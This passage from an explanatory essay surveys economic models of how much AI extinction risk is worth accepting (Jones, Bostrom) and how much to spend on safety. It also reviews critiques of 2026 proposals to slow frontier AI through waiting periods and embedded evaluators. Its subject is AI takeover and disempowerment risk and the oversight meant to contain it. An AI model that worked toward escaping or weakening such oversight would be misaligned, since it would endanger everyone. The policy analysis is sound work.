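The left side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. For the right side, Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, based on the usual estimate of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the right side is about 6. That is less than 10, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another rise in income, so the right side grows. They should stop when it reaches 10.

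How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If someone's income doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. When γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the left side would be only 5, and they should never start using it.

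In a fuller version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited income justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0, the average American is at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

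That ceiling does not apply to longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so people are risking years of life to gain more of them. When γ is 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, almost exactly the lower cutoff. Hubinger's 10% falls well between the two cutoffs. Two people who agree on the risk could therefore disagree about going ahead if only one of them expects AI to extend life.

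Jones prefers values of γ above 1, as economists usually do. At 1 or below, the model implies that unlimited income would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. He also notes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the levels in the table.

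In the model, the risk is fixed in advance, like the odds of a dice roll, which is a picture Amodei rejects. This is the model's most important limitation for judging the 2026 proposals. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, he found that pausing for some time was best in certain cases.

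### How much to spend on safety

People can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person.

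Spending that much makes sense only if it reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove, and that spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the remainder. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. When he ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in about two thirds of them. In nearly all the rest, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

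These estimates count only people alive today. When Jones gave some weight to future people, the average rose to 18.4%. The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, which nobody has measured. Still, 1% of American output is about $850 per person a year, and a government unsure whether such spending would work could start with much less to find out.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much more favourable to building superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. He argues that critics are wrong to compare it to Russian roulette.

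In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Building superintelligence now would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

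These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and usually finds that the best delay is short. Waiting helps little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly. He expects a pause to be most useful just after a system is ready but before its full release, when researchers can study the system itself. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release.

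Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year from the start, which gives them an average of 40 more years. The actual figure is about 0.8%, because most people are not yet old. If the initial risk of extinction is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay under his basic formula is about eight months. With the actual death rate, it is about 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for an aging population. His more elaborate models include other reasons for haste, but this correction alone brings his approach much closer to the case for slowing down.

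Even the corrected version counts only people who already exist. If future generations count fully and humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay would lose about a millionth of that future, so any reduction in extinction risk greater than one in a million would justify it. When only existing people count, the reduction would have to be greater than about 0.8%. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the view that includes future generations, even very long delays could be justified if they made survival more likely. He now sets the question aside, and a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

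In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings no medical gains. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because huge numbers of future people would also live longer. This result again assumes that the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. Future people could still have long lives if AI arrived ten years later, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born. The result is therefore a reason not to give up AI permanently, but only a weak reason to hurry.

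People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But people's interests don't always predict their opinions. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for rushing "abhorrent".

### Whether the plan is too weak

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the waiting period he proposes would probably provide much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

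| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The effect is small because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are uncertain, and because they all come from one group's modeling, their agreement is not independent support.

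A short delay could still be worthwhile. By the earlier rough calculation, a 126-day delay would lead to at most 21 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to be justified. The objection is that 126 days is much shorter than the delay Amodei says is needed. He can answer that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point, that the agency could extend it, and that the government could also block dangerous training. The outline therefore allows a long delay but does not guarantee one.

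Eli Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US negotiates a slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h doesn't help much. The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is close and researchers cannot learn where it lies while development continues. Amodei thinks they can learn this from today's models, which is his main disagreement with Häggström.

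### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the writings of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it.

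Evaluators' pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to join the company they are checking, while those who earn as much will probably depend on money from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

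The November outline would solve part of this by making the access compulsory for every frontier company, but pay would remain a problem. A government could charge the companies a fee and employ the evaluators itself, though it would still have to pay them enough to stay.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes almost the opposite complaint. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He had already told the companies in September that they were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product causes, than require companies to get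 approval.

Testing and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so Sacks's suspicion is reasonable. His suspicion fits the waiting period less well, since that rule would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models and give their rivals time to catch up. Amodei also wants to keep liability, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Liability works for harms that a company can pay for afterwards. It does much less to prevent an extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, or a disaster with damages far beyond what the company could pay.

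### Rivals who might not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem a company faces if it slows down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. When Anthropic called for a slowdown earlier in 2026, a sceptic quoted by Scientific American said that Elon Musk would never agree to one, let alone China. In September, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Their responses don't commit them to slowing down, but a law that applied to all the companies would remove much of the temptation to cheat.

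An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei argues that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on advanced chips that could help preserve it. That lead may be enough for a delay of months. Lifland objects that it is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, so a long slowdown would need China's agreement.

Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could make matters worse. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading company pauses and uses part of its lead to work on safety, but that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up.

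### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

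OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By December, OpenAI's leaders were saying that companies should prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems.

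The US government intervened before the July letter. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore already hold back some models, but it lacks the well-defined process that Amodei wants. In September it took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has also recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

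But the administration has not endorsed a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls President Trump's approach "accelerationist", and Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Amodei's proposed law remains an outline, but some states have acted without waiting for Congress. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither law limits how quickly a company may use one model to build the next.
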